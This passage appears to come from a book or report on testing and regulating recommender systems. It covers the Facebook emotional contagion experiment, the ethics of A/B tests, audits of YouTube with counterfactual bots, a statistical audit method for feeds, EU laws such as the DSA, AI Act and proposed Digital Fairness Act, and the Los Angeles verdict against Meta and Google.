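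Software classed posts as positive or negative by the words in them. It hid some of friends' positive posts from one group of users and some of friends' negative posts from another. Each time the feed loaded, each of these posts had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user. For two control groups, the software hid a similar number of posts at random. The hidden posts still appeared on the friends' own pages.

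People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. The pattern reversed for people who saw fewer negative posts. The largest effects were about 0.02 standard deviations, which only a very large sample could have detected. They were also effects on what people wrote, which isn't the same as how they felt. Someone whose friends seem to be having a bad week may keep cheerful news to themselves out of tact.

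The researchers said that users had given informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's data use policy when they opened their accounts. Critics replied that nobody reads such a policy as permission to try to alter their mood, and that users couldn't opt out because they didn't know about the experiment. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided that its ethics board didn't need to review the study because Facebook had collected the data. In a later expression of concern, the journal said that Facebook, as a private company, didn't have to follow the federal rules on research with human subjects, but that its practices may not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the right to opt out.

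Facebook's defenders had a reasonable point that it was inconsistent to object to this experiment but not to the company's everyday control over which posts people saw. Its routine tests probably changed some people's feeds more than the experiment did. But the small average effect could hide a larger one on a few people who were already depressed, and the researchers had no way to identify them or offer them help.

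Researchers have also studied emotional contagion without changing anyone's feed. In *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, Coviello, Sohn, Kramer and colleagues (2014) used data from millions of Facebook users and found that rainfall affected the emotional content of people's posts and of their friends' posts in cities where it wasn't raining. In *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, Ferrara and Yang (2015) observed a random sample of Twitter users for a week and compared what those users had seen and posted with a statistical model of what to expect without contagion. Ferrara and Yang chose this design partly because experiments like Facebook's change what huge numbers of people see, with unknown consequences.

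Natural experiments avoid the consent problem but can't replace experiments on recommenders. Rain works as a natural experiment because it changes people's moods independently of what their friends are doing. No similar outside event determines which headlines readers see or how a platform weights replies.

### Objecting to the comparison

Some of the discomfort may be about experiments in general. In *Objecting to Experiments That Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* (2019), Michelle Meyer and colleagues reported 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a list of safety steps. Most people did not object to printing the list on the doctors' badges or hanging it on a poster in the treatment room. Many more objected when the director randomly assigned patients to one or the other to find out which saved more lives.

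Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, defend this finding against a critique by Mazar and colleagues. Mazar's team replicated one study exactly and got the same result. They changed the scenarios in six further studies, for example by asking people to rate several hospitals on several scales, and concluded that the aversion was "neither generalizable nor robust". Bas and colleagues question whether the results justify that conclusion, and they count the exact replication as evidence that the effect is real. The two teams disagree mostly about how widely the effect applies.

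Averages can also exaggerate aversion to experiments. Suppose 30% of people object to the badge and a different 30% object to the poster. An experiment that uses both might then draw objections from 60% of people, even if none of them object to experiments in general. To rule this out, researchers have to compare each person's rating of the experiment with their rating of the policy they like less.

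Even if the aversion is real, it doesn't excuse every test. Meyer and colleagues asked about policies that people accept when no experiment is involved. Many Facebook users would presumably have objected to hiding their friends' happy posts even without an experiment. And if an operator already has good evidence that a headline misleads people, randomising who sees it doesn't make showing it acceptable.

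### Testing for manipulation without consent

A critic who wants to know whether B's headline misleads readers needs a randomised test, but telling readers exactly what the test is about could change how they react. So the best way to detect covert influence also involves influencing people without their full knowledge.

Forbidding such tests wouldn't protect readers if the app could still launch the headline untested. Shown to a million readers, the vivid headline would cause 56,000 more unwelcome clicks than the plain one. A test large enough to detect the drop in welcome clicks would show it to about 16,300 people and cause around 900 extra unwelcome clicks. But testing protects the other readers only if the company is willing to drop the headline if welcome clicks fall. If the test measured only clicks, the vivid headline would do better, and the other 983,700 readers would get it too.

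General consent, given through the terms of service or a notice at sign-up, covers nearly everyone, so an experiment's results apply to the whole audience. But it tells people very little. It seems adequate for comparing two honest headlines, particularly if the notice is easy to understand and people can opt out without losing the service, but it isn't adequate for trying to change someone's mood or political views.

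Opt-in panels allow more meaningful consent. In the browser-extension experiments, participants knew they were in a study and their feeds might change, but not which group they were in. However, volunteers may not be representative of all users. If a system harms 2% of users, and those users are half as likely as others to volunteer, they would make up about 1% of the panel, and the experimenter would need about four times as many people to detect the average harm. Panels are better at measuring effects on typical users than at finding the few who are most at risk.

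Ethics review lets someone other than the team that wants the result decide whether a test should run, though it can't give consent on anybody's behalf. Reviewers could exclude children, limit how long a test runs, set a level of harm at which it must stop, and require the operator to tell people afterwards and let them withdraw their data. Reviewing every change of button colour would waste time, so a sensible rule would select tests by what they try to change. The reviewers would also need to be independent of the company. As the Facebook case showed, when a company and a university work together, each may assume that the other is responsible for the ethics.

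Publishing the results of a test doesn't help the people who were in it, but it lets outsiders check the company's judgement and saves others from repeating a harmful experiment. However, Facebook drew far more criticism for publishing one small effect than companies usually do for tests they keep private, and an executive could easily conclude that it is safer to publish nothing. Requiring companies to register tests above a certain level of risk before they begin, and to report the results of all of them, would reduce the advantage of secrecy. The reports would have to include harms as well as clicks, since companies could otherwise use a public list of winning headlines to learn how to mislead readers.

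## Outside audits and what the law requires

Outside researchers can run some tests of a recommender, called audits, without help from the company that operates it. They can use automated accounts, ask users for their records, or compare the feeds that different accounts receive. Audits are good at measuring exposure, meaning what a system shows to whom. Regulators often have to establish more than exposure, and how much more depends on the law they use.

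### Bots that replay a real history

Early audits of YouTube used programs that clicked through its recommendations by a fixed rule, and found the recommendations politically slanted. But slanted recommendations make a user's viewing more partisan only if the user would otherwise have watched something less partisan.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, built the missing comparison from the desktop browsing records of a large American panel. For each of 125 people, they took 120 consecutive videos the person had watched between October 2021 and December 2022. Four automated accounts, or bots, watched the first 60 in the same order, so YouTube had the same viewing history for each bot. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. Of the other three, one played the top video in the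 sidebar, one played a random video from the sidebar's top 30, and one played a random video from the home page's top 15.

The researchers scored every video by the politics of its channel. On average, the three rule-following bots watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. The gap was small for people who watched mostly centrist news and largest for those who watched the most far-right content. The gap hardly changed over the 60 videos, so the bots didn't drift steadily towards the extremes.

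Only 1.12% of the viewing histories in the sample were mostly far-right, and the researchers chose 93 of their 125 people from that group. Such people rarely volunteer for experiments, but a bot can copy their viewing, so researchers don't need to recruit them.

In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost vanished from the sidebar within about 30 videos, whether the history was 30 videos long or 120. They lasted longer on the home page, especially after a long history.

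Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch on YouTube mostly reflects their own preferences. The comparison doesn't fully support this, because the copied histories come from people who were already getting YouTube's recommendations. If years of recommendations had given someone a taste for far-right videos, the method would count that taste as the person's own.

The bots also choose differently from people. Suppose 3 of the 30 videos in a sidebar are far-right. A bot that picks at random will play one 10% of the time, while a person who is looking for them may play one every time. The study is therefore good evidence that YouTube, since its 2019 changes, doesn't pull passive viewers towards extreme politics. It is weaker evidence about people who pick the most extreme video available, and it provides no evidence about whether viewers were glad they watched what they did.

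### Records that users donate

European data-protection law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. In data donation, they pass that copy to researchers, as the participants in the Netflix autoplay trial did with their viewing records. Donated records can cover years of use on every device, and donors, unlike bots, can answer survey questions.

The records often leave out what people saw and ignored. Suppose a donor's file shows 40 clicks on articles about dieting. If the app showed 50 such articles, the donor clicked on 80% of them. If it showed 2,000, the donor ignored 98% of them, and the app kept showing more. A file that lists only clicks looks the same in both cases. This is less of a problem for full-screen video feeds. Each video starts playing as soon as it appears, so a viewing history can come close to a full record of what the person was shown.

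Donors are also volunteers, and the company decides what goes into the file. Donation doesn't randomise anything, so researchers who want to measure an effect have to run their own experiment, for example by asking a random half of the donors to change a setting.

### Telling two feeds apart

Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, propose a test for any rule that can take the form "the system should behave similarly for these two inputs". One example is a rule that left-leaning and right-leaning users should get similar medical articles about COVID-19. The auditor needs only black-box access, meaning the ability to submit inputs, including those of imaginary users, and see the resulting feeds.

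The test treats a feed of $m$ items as a random sample from some distribution. The auditor estimates that distribution's parameters from each of the two feeds, calls the estimates $\hat\theta$ and $\hat\theta'$, and fails the system if they are too far apart:

$$(\hat\theta-\hat\theta')^{\top}I(\hat\theta)\,(\hat\theta-\hat\theta')\ \ge\ \frac{2}{m}\,\chi^2_r(1-\epsilon)$$

Here $r$ is the number of parameters and $\epsilon$ is the chance of wrongly failing a system that treats both inputs alike. The Fisher information, $I$, measures how precisely we can estimate the parameters from each item. The last term comes from a standard statistical table.

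Suppose a rule says that lingering on a few dieting videos must not increase the share of such videos in a teenager's feed. An auditor creates two accounts that are identical except that one lingers on dieting videos. That account gets 40 dieting videos out of 100, and the other gets 30. The only parameter is the share of dieting videos, so $I$ is 1/(0.3 × 0.7), or about 4.76. The left side is then 0.1² × 4.76 = 0.048. With $\epsilon$ at 5%, the threshold is 0.02 × 3.84 = 0.077, so the system passes. If the auditor collects 400 videos from each account and finds the same shares, the threshold falls to 0.019 and the system fails.

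Cen and Shah prove that if a system passes the audit and the feeds are long, nobody could reliably tell from people's decisions which of the two feeds they had seen. This holds for any user and any decision, because the inputs can affect decisions only through the feed. The auditor can therefore offer a guarantee about behaviour without collecting data on any users.

But failing the test doesn't show that anyone's decisions changed, let alone for the worse. With enough data, the test will detect differences too small to matter. *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) describes a related black-box procedure that uses "tolerant" tests, which allow for small differences.

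Passing the test doesn't show that a feed is good, either. If the news app gave every reader the misleading headline for article B, any two readers' feeds could match perfectly and pass. The basic version of the test also ignores order. Two feeds with the same videos would pass even if one had the dieting videos at the top and the other at the bottom, unless the auditor included position in the description of each video.

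The auditor also has to decide how many failures to allow. A system that treats everybody alike has a 64% chance of failing at least one of 20 independent comparisons, each tested at the 5% significance level. Cen and Shah suggest that a platform should fail the audit only if it fails more than a set share of the comparisons.

They also find that the test gives platforms a reason to make feeds more varied along the dimension the rule protects, because more variety within each feed makes a given difference between two feeds harder to detect. The added variety might help someone stuck in a narrow feed, but a company could also pass by adding random filler.

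### What a regulator has to prove

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets rules for online platforms, with extra duties for those that have at least 45 million users a month in the EU. The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI outright. The provisions most relevant to recommenders require quite different kinds of proof:

| Provision | Rule | What the regulator has to show |
|---|---|---|
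| DSA, Article 25 | No interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair free and informed decisions | The design has one of these effects |
| DSA, Article 27 | Explain the recommender's main parameters and any options for changing them, in plain language | The explanation is missing or inadequate |
| DSA, Article 34 | Very large platforms must assess systemic risks at least once a year, including risks to minors and mental well-being | The company missed a risk or assessed it badly |
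| DSA, Article 35 | They must also take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks | The measures fall short |
| DSA, Article 38 | They must offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling | The option is missing |
| DSA, Article 40 | They must give data to regulators and approved researchers | The company withheld data it owed |
| AI Act, Article 5 | No AI that materially distorts behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or by exploiting certain vulnerabilities, if significant harm results or is reasonably likely | The technique or exploitation, the distortion and the harm |

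Compliance with Articles 27 and 38 is the easiest to check, since an investigator can read the required explanation and look for the required option. But a company can comply with both and still run a harmful feed.

Article 25 comes closest to a ban on manipulation, but has large gaps. It covers only platforms that distribute what their users post, so it probably doesn't apply to Netflix or to a news app that shows its own articles. It also excludes practices that existing EU consumer or data-protection law already covers.

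The Commission based its first DSA fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, partly on Article 25. X's blue tick had once meant that the company had checked who owned an account, but by then anyone could buy one. Investigators could compare what the tick implied with what X did to verify accounts, but a ranking seldom implies anything that can be checked this way.

Article 5 of the AI Act applies only if people took a decision they would not otherwise have taken. A randomised test is the natural way to show this. Distorting behaviour can be either the objective or the effect, so a company can breach the article without aiming to distort anything. B's headline may well be deceptive, but it would almost certainly be legal under this article because two wasted minutes are not significant harm.

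Articles 34 and 35 cover what the company did to find and reduce risks, so the Commission can win a case under them without proving that the recommender harmed any particular user. This helps explain why the Commission has used them against feeds.

Article 40 could give outsiders much better evidence. Researchers who study systemic risks in the EU can apply to a national regulator for access to a very large platform's internal data, if they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. The detailed rules, which have applied since October 2025, give A/B test results as an example of what researchers can request. Researchers can ask what happened when a company changed its ranking, but Article 40 doesn't let them run their own experiments by assigning users to a new ranking.

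### The Commission's cases against TikTok and Meta

In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design breached the DSA. It objected to infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender, and said TikTok had not adequately assessed how these could lead to compulsive use. The Commission also said that TikTok had disregarded warning signs, such as how long minors used the app at night, and that the app's screen-time reminders were too easy to dismiss. TikTok called the findings false and without merit, and said it would challenge them.

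One remedy the Commission suggested was effective breaks in screen time, including at night. The bedtime campaign on a Chinese video platform suggests such measures can backfire, because late-night use rose among the users assigned to it. Those reminders were celebrity videos that viewers could swipe past, so a break that actually stops the feed might work better, but a description of the measure isn't enough to tell whether it reduces use.

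The European Commission issued preliminary findings on Meta's design in July 2026. In November it issued further preliminary findings on TikTok, this time about the content of the feed. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission says that repeated exposure to such content can damage mental health, especially among minors and vulnerable adults. Its findings concern both TikTok's assessment of this risk and the company's measures against it.

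Bots could test much of this. An auditor could replay a teenager's viewing history on two accounts, have one linger on videos about sadness, and count how many more of them it gets than the other. The switching experiment on YouTube suggests also counting how many other videos someone has to watch before the sad ones go away. Neither count would show how the videos affect viewers. Some unhappy viewers may find comfort in hearing from people who feel the same, while others get worse.

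After a preliminary finding, the company can see the Commission's evidence, reply to it and offer changes before the Commission decides. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

### The Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would cover many of the services Article 25 leaves out. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a 2005 consumer law that the Commission says predates the "attention economy". Each country writes its own version of a directive, so the EU has 27 versions of the current law. The new act would be a regulation, which applies directly in every country, and the Commission could enforce parts of it centrally. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament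 and the Council, which represents the member states, have yet to take positions on the proposal, and the rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force.

Article 10 would forbid traders to run an online interface that will probably "deceive or manipulate consumers" or have some other material effect on their economic behaviour that distorts it. It would apply to any trader with an online interface, including Netflix and the news app. Because the design would only have to be likely to deceive, a regulator wouldn't have to find people it had already deceived.

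Consumer law has traditionally covered purchases, and scrolling through a free feed doesn't involve one. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that Article 3 would treat continued use of a service as a "transactional decision", the kind that consumer law protects. The law would then cover a viewer's decision to watch another episode, and the Netflix autoplay trial would be relevant evidence.

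The proposal also has a blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances. A regulator would need to show only that a company used one of these practices, not that it affected anyone. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports that the list has ten practices, including false claims of low stock, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups, and that the Commission could add more without new legislation. Fake notifications are also on the list. These examples concern notices and purchases, and none would determine whether an engagement-based ranking is lawful.

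Article 17 would mostly require companies to let users switch off addictive features, such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and "streaks" that reward people for returning every day. According to Stanciuc, the duty applies if a company designed a feature to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably have foreseen that it would. The second condition avoids the problem of intent in the headline case, because a company couldn't excuse itself by saying that its software had found the feature by trial and error.

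The proposal follows an earlier one, the KIDS Act, on children online. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the two are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, the articles that would bind companies.

### Too much or too little

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, calls "addictive design" a made-up category (ITIF 2026). Patrick Grady, its head of European technology policy, says social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that no clinical evidence shows the design features in question cause addiction. He also argues that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could cover gripping books and television.

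The objection is a good one against the name, because the experiments on autoplay and self-set limits measured viewing time and self-control, not whether anyone had an addiction. But a rule that lets people switch off autoplay can be justified by the weaker claim that some people use these services more than they want to, partly because of certain features. The evidence for that claim is considerably better, since most people in the addiction experiment chose to limit their own use when they could.

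Grady's point about books is harder to answer, because "compulsive" and "excessive" have no clear threshold. A regulator could count use as excessive when the user would have chosen to prevent it. That standard wouldn't apply to people who love long novels, but it would miss people who don't realise they have a problem.

Before there was a proposal, Apple, Google and TikTok told the Commission's consultation that existing law already addresses these harms, according to *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, from the Brussels think tank EPC. They are partly right, as Article 25 shows. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, agrees that consumer law often already prohibits deceptive design, but argues that the practices spread anyway because regulators had to prove unfairness case by case.

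Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, thinks the proposal is too weak. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn attention-maximising features off by default, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. She expects an off switch to work as badly as cookie banners, with confusing menus that annoy users and protect few of them. She also worries that companies will cite the switch as a defence against the general ban on manipulation.

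Meta's figures on like counts support her view of defaults, since far more people left the counts hidden when that was the default than chose to hide them. Most people who would benefit from an off switch for autoplay could easily never use it. But some people want autoplay, including many of those who had turned it off for the Netflix trial. Asking everyone once, with neither answer preselected, would avoid guessing what they want.

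Domínguez de Olazábal cites the consultation, in which 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred that users opt in to such features. Consultation respondents are not a random sample, and this figure leaves out those who opposed any action. Albert, Sax and Helberger had argued for an ambitious law on broader grounds in *Digital Fairness Act* (May 2026). They say that manipulative and addictive designs follow predictably from business models that depend on engagement, and that companies know far more about their users than users know about the companies.

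The Commission estimates in its impact assessment that its measures would prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, including the value of lost time. Anyone making such an estimate has to decide which hours were lost, and can't settle that from usage records.

### The Los Angeles verdict

In the United States, the main test so far has been a private lawsuit. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of Instagram and YouTube. The plaintiff, a young woman identified as K.G.M., said she had become addicted to both as a child and that this had damaged her mental health. The damages came to $6 million, with $4.2 million to be paid by Meta and $1.8 million by Google. Both companies disputed the verdict, and Google said it planned to appeal.

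American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiff's lawyers had to blame the design instead. A factorial test tries to measure this difference between item and frame, but the jury had to judge it without one, because nobody can observe how K.G.M.'s childhood would have gone with the same videos and no autoplay.

The jury had to decide whether the design was a substantial factor in harming one particular person. Meta argued that her difficulties came from her home life. Even an excellent randomized experiment could not have settled this. Suppose an experiment showed that a design raised the share of teenagers with depression from 10% to 13%. If the design prevented depression in nobody, then 3 of every 13 depressed users, or 23%, would have been well without it, but the experiment would not identify which ones. Jurors have to judge whether the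 plaintiff is one of them from testimony, medical records and the company's internal documents.

The case was a test for thousands of similar claims. A verdict can pressure companies to change a design, but it doesn't measure how many people that design harms.

### Legal standards without numbers

Under EU consumer law, courts usually judge a practice by how it would affect the average consumer. The 2005 directive states that this is "not a statistical test" and leaves courts to decide what the typical reaction would be. A court could therefore rule against B's vivid headline without any experiment. Even if a perfect experiment showed that 70% of clicks on that headline were unwelcome, compared with 30% for A's plain headline, the law doesn't specify where between those figures a headline becomes deceptive.

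The average-consumer standard is particularly ill-suited to judging a recommender that singles out the few users who are susceptible. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would recognise that someone can be vulnerable because of their circumstances as well as their age or disability. But the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the circumstances would have to be grave enough to impair the person's judgement. A lonely or tired user might not qualify, and an outside auditor usually can't tell which users are lonely or tired.

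The operator could often find out how its recommender affects users, and Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets regulators ask how it tests its algorithms. But if its A/B tests recorded only clicks and minutes, it will have no data on regret or lost sleep to hand over. Article 35 lists testing recommender systems among the ways to reduce risk, so the Commission could press a platform to start asking users about these effects, although the article doesn't say which outcomes a test should include.
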